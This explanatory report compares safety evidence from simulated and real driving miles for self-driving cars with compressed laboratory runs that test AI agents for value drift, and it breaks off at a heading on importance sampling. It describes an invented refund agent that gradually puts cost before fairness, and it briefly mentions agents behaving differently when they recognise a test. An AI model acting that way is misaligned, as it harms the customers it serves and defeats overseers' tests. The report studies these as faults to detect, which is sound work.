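# Simulated driving miles as a precedent for testing value drift in AI agents

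## How self-driving cars are tested and what value drift is

A self-driving car uses hardware and software to do all the driving under stated conditions. Developers test these cars on public roads, on closed tracks and in simulators, and they disagree with their critics about how much the simulated driving proves. Researchers face a similar question with AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out long tasks with little supervision. They worry that an agent's priorities may shift over months of use, which they call value drift, and they would like to detect it in laboratory runs that last hours or days.

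### Roads, tracks and simulators

On public roads, developers first test the software with a safety driver, a person at the wheel who takes over when it errs, and later remove that person. This changes what the test can show, because a safety driver who brakes early prevents the developer from seeing what the software would have done next. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, the robotaxi company's account of its own engineering, similarly reports that driving without a human in the car brings up new situations that supervised driving and simulation may hide.

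Tests on public roads take place in real traffic, but engineers cannot produce dangerous events there on demand. On a closed track, they can stage such an event with a second car or a dummy pedestrian and repeat it. The physics is still real, but the other road users follow a script, and a crew can test only a few variations a day. In a simulator, the software drives through a computed world, where engineers can run thousands of tests at once and crashes injure no one.

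*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, requires the approval authority to test selected functions on a track and check the car's overall behaviour in real traffic. Manufacturers may also use simulation, particularly for situations that are hard to produce on a track or a road, if they show how its results correlate with physical tests. Simulation cannot replace the physical tests that the regulation lists.

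The United Nations vehicle forum approved a worldwide framework along similar lines in June 2026. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) describes a documented safety case based on simulation, track tests and road validation. UN News (2026) adds that virtual test tools must meet "strict credibility criteria". The binding version is not yet in force. The treaty's members have six months from 30 July 2026 to object (United Nations, 2026).

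### One cut-in, replayed and then simulated

Suppose a developer's car is on a motorway with a person driving, and its sensors record everything around it. A slower car cuts in ahead, and the gap closes at 30 km/h. At that closing speed the European Commission expects an automated car with belted passengers to avoid the crash if the time to collision, at the moment of the cut-in, is more than 0.94 seconds. (The other car must also have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.) The figure comes from braking arithmetic:

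minimum time = v/(2b) + r + t/2

Here v is the closing speed (8.33 metres per second), b is the deceleration under full braking (6 metres per second squared), r is the 0.1 seconds before braking starts, and t is the 0.3 seconds the brakes take to reach full force. The terms are 0.69, 0.10 and 0.15 seconds, which add up to 0.94 seconds, or a gap of just under eight metres at the closing speed.

The easiest way to test how a new version of the software would have handled the event is log replay. The computer plays back the recording, and every other road user repeats what it did that day. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, describe how this works in nuPlan, a public test bed with 1,282 hours of human driving from four cities. In nuPlan's open-loop mode, even the tested car keeps to its recorded path. The software only proposes a route,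 and its score depends on how closely the proposal matches what the human driver did. If the human braked and the software proposes a lane change, the software loses marks, but the test doesn't show what would have happened after the lane change.

Engineers can also let the software control the car while the recorded traffic replays around it. This works as long as the car stays near its recorded path. But if the new version brakes half a second earlier than the human did, the car behind runs into it, because that car is repeating its recorded movements and can't slow down as a real driver would have.

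Avoiding these false collisions requires simulated traffic that responds to the self-driving car. In nuPlan's reactive mode, each simulated vehicle starts from its recorded position and speed, then follows the Intelligent Driver Model, a rule that adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead of it. If the self-driving car brakes, the car behind it now brakes too. Pedestrians and cyclists still move as recorded, because Karnchanachari and colleagues judged their behaviour too hard to model.

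Researchers use the term "closed-loop" inconsistently. Karnchanachari and colleagues apply it to any run in which the software moves the car, even if the surrounding traffic is replayed. *DriveE2E* (2025), another driving benchmark, has this setup, with computed camera views and replayed traffic. For safety evidence, the most important difference is whether the surroundings react to the tested system. This report therefore uses "closed-loop simulation" to mean tests in which they react, unlike log replay.

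How realistically simulated traffic reacts depends on the model that controls it. *DriveE2E* lists reactive models that "may be unstable or unrealistic" among the limits of closed-loop tests. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) argues that researchers have not tested well enough whether simulated traffic responds properly to a car that leaves its recorded path, because many benchmarks mainly reward similarity to the recording. In the experiments in *RECAST* (2026), the same driving software got different closed-loop results when only the method of rendering the other vehicle changed. These problems all concern fidelity, meaning how closely results in a simulator match results in the world.

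Each run in *RECAST* lasted 16 seconds. A car at 100 km/h covers about 440 metres in that time, so three or four such runs make up a mile. A simulated mile is a mile that the software drives in a computer-generated world, and it may consist of four versions of one cut-in or a stretch of empty road. Waymo counts its simulated miles in the tens of billions, but such a total does not show what the miles contained.

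### From scenarios to a failure rate

The cut-in is an example of a scenario, a short sequence of traffic events with set parameters. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) describes how engineers refine a scenario. The engineers first describe it in words ("a car cuts in") and put that description into machine-readable form. They then give each parameter a range, such as closing speeds from 10 to 60 km/h, and finally pick exact values for a single test.

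The relevant scenarios depend on the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, in which the system is meant to work. A robotaxi's domain might be the streets of one city when there is no snow. The pass mark can change with the domain. For automated valet parking at no more than 30 km/h, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) drops the time threshold for cut-ins and requires the system to avoid every collision with road users or obstacles in its path.

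The domain defines which situations can occur but not how often. Engineers also need an operational profile, which is a probability distribution over the situations that arise in real use. With a profile they can compute a failure rate, the number of failures per unit of exposure, where exposure is the amount of operation measured in miles, hours or scenarios. A failure can be a crash, a near miss or a moment when a human had to take over, so a rate means little without a definition of failure.

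Zhao and colleagues write the chance of failure in a randomly chosen scenario as a weighted sum:

θ = θ₁p₁ + θ₂p₂ + … + θₙpₙ

Each θᵢ is the chance of failure within one class of scenario, and each pᵢ is that class's share of real driving. Suppose, with invented figures, that cut-ins make up 2% of scenarios, and that the software fails in one in 1,000 cut-ins but only one in 100,000 of all other scenarios. The overall rate is then about 3 failures per 100,000 scenarios. In a city where cut-ins are twice as common, the same software would have a rate of about 5 per 100,000, because the profile has changed even though the list of possible situations has not.

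Real targets are far lower. The European Commission gives an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours. Zhao and colleagues estimate that demonstrating safety at this level would take millions or billions of miles of driving, so developers look for a cheaper source of evidence.

They also point out that the standard statistical models assume a constant failure rate and treat each mile as independent of the others. A software update or a change in the surroundings can break both assumptions. The assumptions are often tolerable for cars, since the software stays fixed between updates. According to Sandhu and colleagues, the new UN framework assumes that a car's software does not learn on the road in ways that alter its driving. EU law is looser on this point and requires manufacturers to document their data processing if they use continuous learning.

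### Agents that change during use

Many AI agents would not meet that assumption. An agent can save notes during one task and use them in later ones, without any change to the underlying model. Its developer can also keep training the model on data from its use, which changes the model itself. Either way, the agent a customer uses in August may behave differently from the one the developer tested in February.

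In an invented example, a shop uses an agent to decide refund claims. Its instructions are to treat customers fairly first and keep costs down second. Each week the agent writes notes on what went well. In March a manager praises it for turning down a doubtful claim, and the agent records that managers like firmness when the evidence is weak. In April it reads the note, turns down more claims, receives no complaints and writes a broader note. By August it is refusing claims that it would have paid in February. The agent now puts cost before fairness, although its instructions have not changed and it never wrote a note telling itself to do so.

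This is value drift, a lasting change, during use, in the goals or priorities that an AI agent acts on. A single bad decision doesn't count, because the change has to last. If the manager had announced a stricter refund policy, the extra refusals wouldn't count either, because the agent would be following the policy and its priorities would be unchanged. The shop could check for drift by giving the August agent, with its notes, the claims from February and comparing its decisions with the original ones.

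That check comes six months late, after real customers have lost money. It also produces only one history, so nobody can tell whether the March praise caused the change or the agent would have drifted anyway. The developer may also have replaced the model by then.

Researchers are therefore interested in compressed runs, laboratory experiments meant to reproduce in hours or days what an agent would undergo in months of deployment. They could feed the refund agent 26 weeks of claims in an afternoon, let it write its notes after each batch, and repeat the sequence a hundred times with the praise and a hundred times without it. Researchers have begun running drift experiments of this general kind. Like tests of self-driving cars, these experiments require a choice between log replay and closed-loop simulation, because old claims will not change in response to a refusal, whereas a real customer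 might send better evidence or complain to the manager.

### Three strengths of one inference

A developer who cites simulated miles and a researcher who cites compressed runs both treat the results of many artificial runs, which are easy to produce, as evidence about long real use. The more they claim, the more support this inference needs.

The most modest claim for artificial runs is that they find faults. If the software brakes too late in a simulated cut-in, engineers can look for the cause and then try the same cut-in on a track. They don't need to know how often such cut-ins happen, and the simulator only has to be realistic enough for the fault to be real. Similarly, if the refund agent's notes drift from "be firm" to "refuse" in a compressed run, the weakness is worth fixing whether it would affect one agent in ten or one in ten thousand. A run without faults proves much less, because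 the simulator may leave out whatever would have caused them.

Claiming that artificial runs estimate a failure rate is a bigger step. Zhao and colleagues borrow a distinction from software engineering between directed testing, which looks for defects, and operational testing, which draws its cases from the operational profile (the mix of situations met in real use) to judge a product's reliability. Mixing the two gives wrong failure rates. With the invented figures above, spending half the test runs on cut-ins would produce about 50 failures per 100,000 scenarios, when the true rate is 3. Testers can correct for this by reweighting the results (importance sampling is the general method), but only if they know how often each kind of scenario occurs in real driving.

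Reweighting does not correct simulator bias, the part of the gap between simulated and real failure rates that remains however many simulations are run. If the simulated drivers are too polite, more runs only give a more precise estimate of the failure rate among polite drivers. To estimate a rate for an agent, such as "two in a hundred will drift within six months", testers would need a realistic mix of claims and some reason to think that an afternoon of batches affects the agent in the same way as half a year does. The estimate would also be unreliable if the agent recognised the test and behaved differently as a result, a problem that researchers call evaluation awareness.

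The strongest claim is that simulated runs can replace real experience. *Autonomy 2.0* (2021) came close to making this claim, but only for development. It proposed moving most evaluation into simulation and turning every recorded drive into a new simulated case, and it expected simulations to become more realistic as the data grew. Waymo relies heavily on simulation but rejects the general claim, saying there is "no substitute" for fully driverless miles. Waymo has a commercial interest in that view, since few rivals have many such miles, but EU law also doesn't allow simulation to replace the physical tests it prescribes. A developer who applied the claim to agents would release the refund agent for six months based only on a weekend of compressed runs, with no supervised trial beforehand and no checks on its decisions afterwards.

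## How many real miles would show that a car is safe

The case for simulation usually starts from a calculation in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research institute RAND. They asked how far self-driving cars would have to drive on real roads to show statistically that they were as safe as human drivers. They found that showing this for deaths would take hundreds of millions of miles under the most favorable assumptions and billions under realistic ones. A test fleet would need decades or centuries to drive that far, so Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot rely on road testing alone to show that their cars are safe before releasing them.

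Showing that a car is safe takes many miles because deaths are rare per mile. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, but Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles, so there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the end of 2015, Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, had driven 1.3 million miles without a death. A fleet ten times as deadly as human drivers would have had an 87% chance of driving that far without one.

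### Miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock begin with a car that never fails during the test, because a perfect run gives the shortest possible distance. Let F be the car's chance of a fatal failure in any one mile. Its chance of completing a mile safely is R = 1 − F, and its chance of completing n miles in a row is Rⁿ. The longer the clean run, the less likely it is that a car with a bad failure rate could have managed it by luck. For a confidence level C, the tester needs a run long enough that

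Rⁿ = 1 − C

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

At 95% confidence, the numerator is ln(0.05), or −2.996. At the human death rate, R is 0.9999999891 and ln(R) is −0.0000000109. Dividing the numerator by ln(R) gives 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

For any rare failure, the formula gives a required distance of about three times the average distance between failures. Human drivers average 92 million miles per death. At 50% confidence, which Kalra and Paddock say the car industry sometimes accepts for components, the required distance drops to 64 million miles, and at 99% it rises to 422 million.

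The 95% means that a car exactly as deadly as human drivers would have had only a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. It is easy to misread as a 95% chance that a car with a clean record is safe.

The European Commission's indicative figure of one death in ten million hours is stricter than the American average. For that figure, the same formula requires 30 million hours without a death, or about 750 million miles at 25 miles per hour.

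### Measuring the rate and beating human drivers

A run with no failures only puts an upper limit on the failure rate. Once a fleet has had some failures, engineers can estimate the rate by dividing the number of failures, x, by the miles driven. If x is above about 30, the margin of error at 95% confidence is roughly 1.96/√x times the estimate. Driving more miles therefore improves the relative precision only by producing more failures.

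To estimate a fleet's death rate to within 20% with 95% confidence, engineers need to observe about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths. A fleet with the human death rate would drive about 8.8 billion miles before killing 96 people, which would take RAND's hundred cars about 400 years. A safer fleet would take longer to reach 96 deaths.

Regulators may care less about the exact rate than about whether the cars are safer than people. Let H be the human failure rate and A the fraction by which the cars improve on it, so that their true rate is (1 − A)H. The cars pass if their estimated rate, plus its margin of error, falls below H. The distance at which a fleet would typically reach that point is

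n = (1 − A)H × (z / (AH))²

Here z is 1.645 for a one-sided test at 95% confidence. If the cars are 20% safer than people, the formula gives 5 billion miles, in which the cars would kill about 43 people and human drivers would kill about 54. But at that distance the typical result falls exactly on the pass mark, so a fleet that really is 20% safer would fail half the time. The test's power, which is its chance of detecting a real improvement, is therefore only 50%. Raising the power to 80% means adding 0.842 to z, which increases the distance to 11 billion miles. Detecting a 5% improvement with the same power would take 215 billion miles.

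Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, so the same formulas give distances that a commercial fleet can cover. Kalra and Paddock set the results side by side:

| What the miles must show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failures, so the rate is at most the human one | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
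| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A 20% improvement on humans, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

### When there are too few deaths for the formula

The comparison formula gives much shorter distances for cars that are far safer than human drivers. For a death rate 80% below the human rate, with 80% power, it gives about 177 million miles. That can't be right, because it is less than the 275 million miles required without a death, and no record could be better than one with no deaths.

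Human drivers would cause about 1.9 deaths in 177 million miles, and the safer cars about 0.4. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 14% chance of causing no deaths over that distance, so a test that tolerates a 5% chance of error could not pass any fleet, even one with no deaths.

The error comes from treating the number of deaths as if it followed a bell curve. Kalra and Paddock allow this approximation only when testers expect more than 30 failures, and they point to exact methods for smaller counts. In the 80%-power formula, the expected count falls below 30 as soon as the improvement exceeds about 31%. Beyond that, testers need the Poisson distribution, which gives the exact chance of k failures when m are expected:

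P(k) = e⁻ᵐ mᵏ / k!

For each number of deaths, testers can then find the distance at which human drivers would have only a 5% chance of having that few. The distance is 275 million miles for no deaths, as before, 435 million for one and 578 million for two. A fleet with a death rate 80% lower than that of human drivers would pass the first of these tests 55% of the time, the second 75% and the third 87%. To get at least 80% power, testers would have to plan for 578 million miles, more than three times what the approximate formula gives.

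### What the formulas take for granted

All these distances depend on the assumption of a constant failure rate, which is acceptable only if the test miles match the mix of conditions the planned service will face. A fleet could drive 275 million miles on quiet suburban streets and still provide little evidence about its safety in a city centre at night.

The formulas also treat miles as independent, although one fault can cause several failures in a row. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, add a second unknown, the chance that a run fails when the previous one has just failed. If that chance is one in two, failures come in clusters with long gaps between them. A stretch without failures is then weaker evidence of safety, because the fleet may be in a gap. In this simple case, the required distance doubles from 275 million miles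 to 550 million.

Software updates can also undermine the assumption that the accident rate is constant. If a test car kills someone, the developer will probably change the software, so the earlier miles will have been driven with a different version. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) argue in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that the overall rate may still stay fairly stable as the main software changes, if a simple backup system prevents most accidents whatever that software does.

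They also tried models that allow the failure rate to change, using 528 disengagements (when control passed to the human driver) from 51 months of Waymo's tests. Their best estimate of the median distance to the next disengagement was 7,000 to 8,000 miles. But such models extend a past trend, so if the latest update has made the car worse, the forecast stays the same until the car fails again. If an AI agent's values drift, the assumption of a constant failure rate would be wrong even without an update.

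The human benchmark is uncertain as well. Kalra and Paddock treat it as a known number to keep the distances short, but they list reasons to doubt it. One year's deaths only estimate the underlying rate, and one study they cite suggests that official figures miss 25% of injuries and 60% of crashes. The American death rate also changes over time. It fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) it has been between about 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014. Using the 2022 rate of 1.34 would shorten the clean run from 275 to 224 million miles, making the test easier only because people were driving worse.

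### Evidence from before the road test

Software engineers faced the same limit long before self-driving cars. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered systems such as aircraft controls, which are allowed to fail only about once in a billion hours. If an assessor knows nothing about a system beforehand and treats all failure rates as equally plausible, then after t hours without a failure, the chance that it will run for another s hours is t/(t + s). The system therefore has only an even chance of lasting as long again as it already has. Supporting a rate of one failure in a billion hours by testing alone would take on the order of a billion hours, which is more than 100,000 years.

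The limit is less severe for an assessor who already knows something about the system. In the 2019 paper, Zhao, Strigini and colleagues propose a method called conservative Bayesian inference. In ordinary Bayesian statistics, the assessor assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before the test, then updates those probabilities with the results. Hardly anyone can justify starting probabilities that detailed, and the answer depends heavily on them when failures are rare.

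Their method asks for less. The assessor only has to state a confidence θ that the car already meets an engineering goal ε, such as a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers. Many sets of probabilities fit that statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the lowest final confidence. For a run without deaths, this worst case is simple. With probability θ the car only just meets the goal, and otherwise its rate is a hair above the limit p that the test is supposed to prove. Working out the distance for a final confidence C gives

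n ≈ ln[(C/(1 − C)) × ((1 − θ)/θ)] / (p − ε)

If p is the human death rate, ε is a hundredth of it and C is 95%, an assessor who is already 95% confident needs no road test. One who starts at 90% needs 69 million miles without a death, about a quarter of RAND's figure. Starting at 50% raises the requirement to 273 million miles, almost exactly RAND's figure, and starting at 10% raises it to 476 million.

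The saving also disappears if anyone dies. The method assumes that every car has some minimum death rate, set at 10⁻¹⁵ per mile in the example, because tyres and engines can fail even if the software is perfect. In the worst case, the "good" version of the car has exactly that rate, which makes a death almost impossible, so a death is very strong evidence for the bad version. Under the paper's theorem, the assessor who began with 90% confidence then needs about 1.6 billion miles to show that the car is as safe as a human driver, compared with 435 million in the ordinary Poisson test.

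The method therefore depends on the evidence for the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest getting it from simulation, or from formal checks on a simple backup system that can bring the car to a safe stop. They admit that nobody has solved the problem of justifying such strong prior beliefs. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), which covers the method at greater length, also finds large advantages only if the car's design supports strong expectations of safety before the road test. To justify driving fewer test miles, a developer would have to persuade a regulator that a car with no road record is probably 100 times safer than human drivers.

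### Waymo's road record

Since 2016, Waymo has driven distances of the kind Kalra and Paddock had in mind. By the end of June 2026, it had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver ("rider-only" miles) in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It drove about 50 million of them from April through June, more than RAND's imaginary fleet would cover in two years.

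The newest peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers covers 56.7 million miles. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) sorted crashes into eleven types and compared them with police-reported crashes and state mileage data. Waymo reports that injury crashes at intersections were 96% less frequent than the human benchmark, and crashes that injured pedestrians were 92% less frequent. eWeek reports an 85% reduction in suspected serious injuries (*Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out of Arguments*). The widely quoted figure of 127 million miles comes from a later update to Waymo's own website, not a journal paper (CleanTechnica, *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, 2025).

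The website now includes data up to June 2026. It applies the methods of the published papers and counts every qualifying crash, whoever was at fault. The crash counts below follow from the published differences and percentages:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | Crashes, Waymo against expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | about 183 against 1,024 |
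| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | about 80 against 437 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | about 3 against 58 |

Three serious crashes are too few to measure Waymo's serious-crash rate precisely. An exact 95% interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8. Even the upper end is far below the benchmark's 58, so Waymo's rate is between 85% and 99% lower than the benchmark, if the benchmark is right. Waymo can therefore show that its serious-crash rate is lower than human drivers' long before it can measure that rate to within 20%.

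The improvement varies a lot by type of crash. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes, where the benchmark predicts 404. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, against a predicted 169, a reduction of only 48%. Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of all Waymo's injury crashes.

The estimated reduction in crashes depends heavily on how the company builds its benchmark. The company uses police reports and mileage from the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction, the estimated reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

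The choice of roads and units has a larger effect. RAND's national benchmark counts injured people on all American roads, at 77 per 100 million miles, or 0.77 per million. Waymo's rate of 0.67 per million counts its own cars' involvement in injury crashes on city streets. Someone who overlooked these differences would conclude that Waymo was only slightly safer than the average driver. Waymo also warns against comparing its crashes per mile with the number of human crashes per mile, because most human crashes involve more than one vehicle. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

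Average mileage data also doesn't show how much people drive at each hour of the day, although crash rates are higher late at night. In *Waymo research*, Awan (2026) describes two further Waymo studies of how time and place change the human benchmark.

### Independent checks and objections

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years (Teoh and colleagues, 2026, *Rise of the machines*). Waymo's cars were 91% less likely to run into the back of another vehicle and 40% less likely to be hit from behind.

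Developers must report even minor bumps to the federal regulator, while human drivers often don't call the police about them. The researchers therefore read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and judged which ones a person would probably have reported. Only 22% qualified, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, and 64 of those involved a Waymo car with no driver. Collision Repair Mag compares these 64 crashes in almost 50 million miles with 900,509 human crashes in about 222 billion miles. The rates are about 1.3 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.1 for people. If chance were the only source of error, Waymo's rate would be between about 60% and 76% lower.

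Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin. The Austin figure means very little, because Waymo had driven just 555,000 miles there, and human drivers would average about two crashes over that distance. The San Francisco figure is harder to dismiss. Waymo claims 90% fewer injury crashes there on its website, but that number covers a longer period, measures a different outcome and uses a benchmark weighted by district. ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports that IIHS found an 81% reduction in injury crashes across all four cities, which is close to Waymo's own 82%.

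Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that the IIHS result rests on a small sample and extensive data cleaning. The small sample alone can't explain a gap this wide, but the cleaning could bias the result because the companies write the crash descriptions themselves. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to judge similar descriptions. Among crashes where the structured record named a police agency, the model labelled 46% as not reportable because the description never mentioned the police or anything else that would make the crash reportable. If the IIHS researchers missed crashes for the same reason, Waymo's true crash rate is higher than they estimated. But the true count would have to be about 203 crashes, instead of 64, to eliminate the difference between Waymo and human drivers.

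Jang mainly compares the mix of crashes, which requires no mileage data, so the comparison can include every company that reports. Single-vehicle crashes and turns across another vehicle's path make up a smaller share of crashes than in human driving, in line with the large reductions at intersections that Kusano and colleagues found. Jang also finds that about 52% of driverless crashes involved a car with no passengers, and estimates that having nobody inside to injure explains about 42% of the apparent difference in severity between driverless and human crashes. Waymo answers that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car. Since airbag crashes have fallen by the same 82% as injury crashes, empty seats probably account for only part of the fall in injuries.

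Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an American campaign group, points out that Waymo had driven only about 0.004% of the distance Americans drive in a year, as The Verge Today reports. The margin of error depends on how many crashes Waymo's cars have had and hardly at all on how far everyone else has driven, so this percentage doesn't show that the sample is too small. The objection is stronger when applied to coverage, because the miles come from a few warm cities. Quartz (2026) reports a similar concern from analysts, who note that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The results are therefore weak evidence of how safe the cars would be in snow, on country roads or on freeways.

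### Which of RAND's distances Waymo has covered

Waymo's 271.3 million miles exceed all six of RAND's distances for injuries and crashes. The distances that assume no injuries or crashes no longer apply, because the cars have had both, but those events make the other tests possible. With about 183 injury crashes, the margin of error on Waymo's injury rate is around 14%, better than the 20% that Kalra and Paddock asked for. Comparing the cars with human drivers took fewer miles than they had assumed, because they planned for a 20% improvement and Waymo reports one of about 80%. For an improvement that large, the Poisson test needs a distance over which human drivers would have 6.3 events of the type being compared. At the benchmark of 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, that is about 30 million miles, which Waymo had passed by the time of its 2025 paper.

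By the end of June 2026, Waymo had not driven any of the distances RAND calculated for deaths. It was less than 4 million miles short of the shortest, 275 million, or about a week's driving at its recent pace. But that distance is enough only if nobody has died in a crash involving its cars, and Waymo has not claimed that. It includes deaths in its "serious injury or worse" category and says it has too few miles for a separate result. One death would raise the requirement to 435 million miles, and two to 578 million. At 200 million miles a year, the fleet would reach 578 million around the end of 2027. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles by RAND's estimate, or more than 40 years at that pace.

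RAND's benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles includes motorcycles, lorries, freeways and rural roads, so a fair figure for cars on city streets could be higher or lower. Waymo pools the miles of all its software versions, because splitting them would leave too few crashes to analyse. Its safety record is therefore an average of past versions, weighted towards recent ones because the fleet has grown, and the latest update could still be worse.

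Kalra and Paddock's argument was about proving that cars are safe before release, but Waymo's cars drove these miles after release, most of them in a commercial ride service. Waymo approves each new version before releasing it, using tests that include simulation, and treats the road record as a later check on that decision.

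## The developers' case for simulated miles

Developers have to judge a new version of self-driving software before it has a road record. Waymo's driverless fleet covers about 17 million miles a month and has had about one serious crash per 90 million miles. If an update doubled that rate, the fleet would have a 69% chance of no serious crash in its first month, compared with 83% for the old version. Developers would probably learn of the mistake from the road record only after the cars had hurt people.

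Developers use simulation to find such mistakes before release. Waymo gives the example of a vehicle that suddenly cuts across three lanes of a freeway. Such events are too rare to wait for and hard to stage safely. In a simulator, engineers can repeat the event as often as they like and change one detail at a time, such as the other car's speed. They can also test the old and new software on exactly the same event, which is impossible in real traffic.

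At Waymo, automated systems pick out useful events from the fleet's driving and label them. The company then retrains its models, tests them in simulation and reviews the results for safety. Because people can't watch all this driving, a second AI system, the Waymo Critic, looks for mistakes on the road and in simulation, from broken traffic laws to uncomfortable braking. Waymo says that without a good critic the driving software risks "grading its own homework". But Waymo builds both systems, so they could still miss the same problems.

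### What Waymo's totals count

By 2019, Waymo had announced 10 billion simulated miles. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) mention virtual deployment "over billions of miles" as one way the company looks for crashes that its software might cause. In February 2026, Waymo cited "billions of miles in virtual worlds" and nearly 200 million driverless miles on real roads. By August, the simulated figure was "tens of billions".

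The August figure for simulated miles could be a weekly count or a running total. Waymo writes that its Critic examines "the millions of road miles traveled each week (and tens of billions in simulation)". If the simulated figure is weekly, Waymo simulates more miles each week than it had simulated in total by 2019, and at least 5,000 for every mile its cars drive. If it is a running total, Waymo has simulated at least 100 miles for every driverless road mile so far.

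Neither of the 2026 statements defines a simulated mile. Neither specifies whether log replay counts the same as closed-loop simulation, or whether the simulator has to produce camera and lidar data or can give the software a list of nearby objects. They also don't specify whether a mile counts again each time a new version of the software drives it. If it does, a developer that ran 1,000 versions through the same 10,000 miles of difficult events could report 10 million miles without adding any new events.

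### The Waymo World Model

In February 2026, Waymo introduced the Waymo World Model, which generates the surroundings for simulated drives. It builds on Genie 3, a model that Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied collection of videos to create interactive 3D environments. Waymo trained Genie 3 further to produce matching camera images and lidar data, the distance measurements a car's laser scanners would return.

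According to Waymo, most of the industry trains its simulators only on recordings from its own cars. The World Model can also draw on what Genie learned from videos. Waymo's demonstrations include a tornado, a flooded street with floating furniture, a truck facing the wrong way and blocking the road, and an elephant.

Engineers can control a scene in three ways. They can send the car along a different path from the recorded one, for example to see whether it could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding. Simulators that only reconstruct a recorded scene break down when the new path leads too far from what the cameras recorded, whereas the World Model generates the missing views. Engineers can also change the road layout, the traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users. Finally, they can type a request for different weather, another time of day or an entirely new scene.

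The model can also convert ordinary dashcam footage into the camera and lidar data that Waymo's car would have recorded in the same place. Waymo considers this the most realistic option because it starts from real footage. Long scenes are harder to keep stable and need more computing, so Waymo has built a more efficient version of the model for them.

Waymo calls the simulated scenes "hyper-realistic", but its announcement includes only demonstrations, with no measurements of how closely the software's behaviour in them matches its behaviour on the road. Testing in these scenes may still reveal faults, but it can't establish how often the software would fail in service, because nobody knows how often a Waymo car would encounter unusual hazards such as an elephant.

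### The curse of rarity

Simulating ordinary traffic does not make crashes easier to study, because they are as rare in a realistic simulation as on the road. Liu and Feng (2022) describe this problem in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*. The events that matter are so uncommon that most of the data contains little information about them, and the rarer they are, the more data is needed.

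Arief, Cen and colleagues (2022), in *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties*, give a formula for the number of simulated runs. Let μ be the chance of a failure in one run, ε the relative error that testers will accept, and δ the risk they accept of a larger error. A sufficient number of runs is

n = (1 − μ) / (μ δ ε²)

For a failure rate of one in a million, measured to within 10% with a 5% risk of a larger error, this formula gives 2 billion runs. The formula is conservative, and the bell-curve approximation that Kalra and Paddock used would give about 384 million. With either method, testing a car that is ten times safer takes ten times as many runs.

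The rarity of critical examples also makes a system harder to train. A learning algorithm adjusts a neural network by averaging the corrections from individual examples. Liu and Feng consider a case where the corrections from ordinary driving cancel out, so removing those examples leaves the average unchanged and reduces its variance. If ordinary and critical examples are equally noisy, and only one in a million is critical, the variance falls by a factor of at least a million.

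Engineers still have to decide which examples are critical. The system has to learn from near misses in which the car did the right thing, as well as from crashes. Even a recording of a crash may begin with several seconds of ordinary driving from which the system learns nothing.

The number of variables causes a separate problem, the curse of dimensionality. If engineers test ten values of each variable, three variables produce 1,000 combinations and 20 variables produce 10²⁰. Traffic has many more than 20 variables, since every vehicle can change speed or lane at every moment. Liu and Feng say most earlier methods for finding rare crashes therefore worked only for short scenes with few other road users.

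### How importance sampling works

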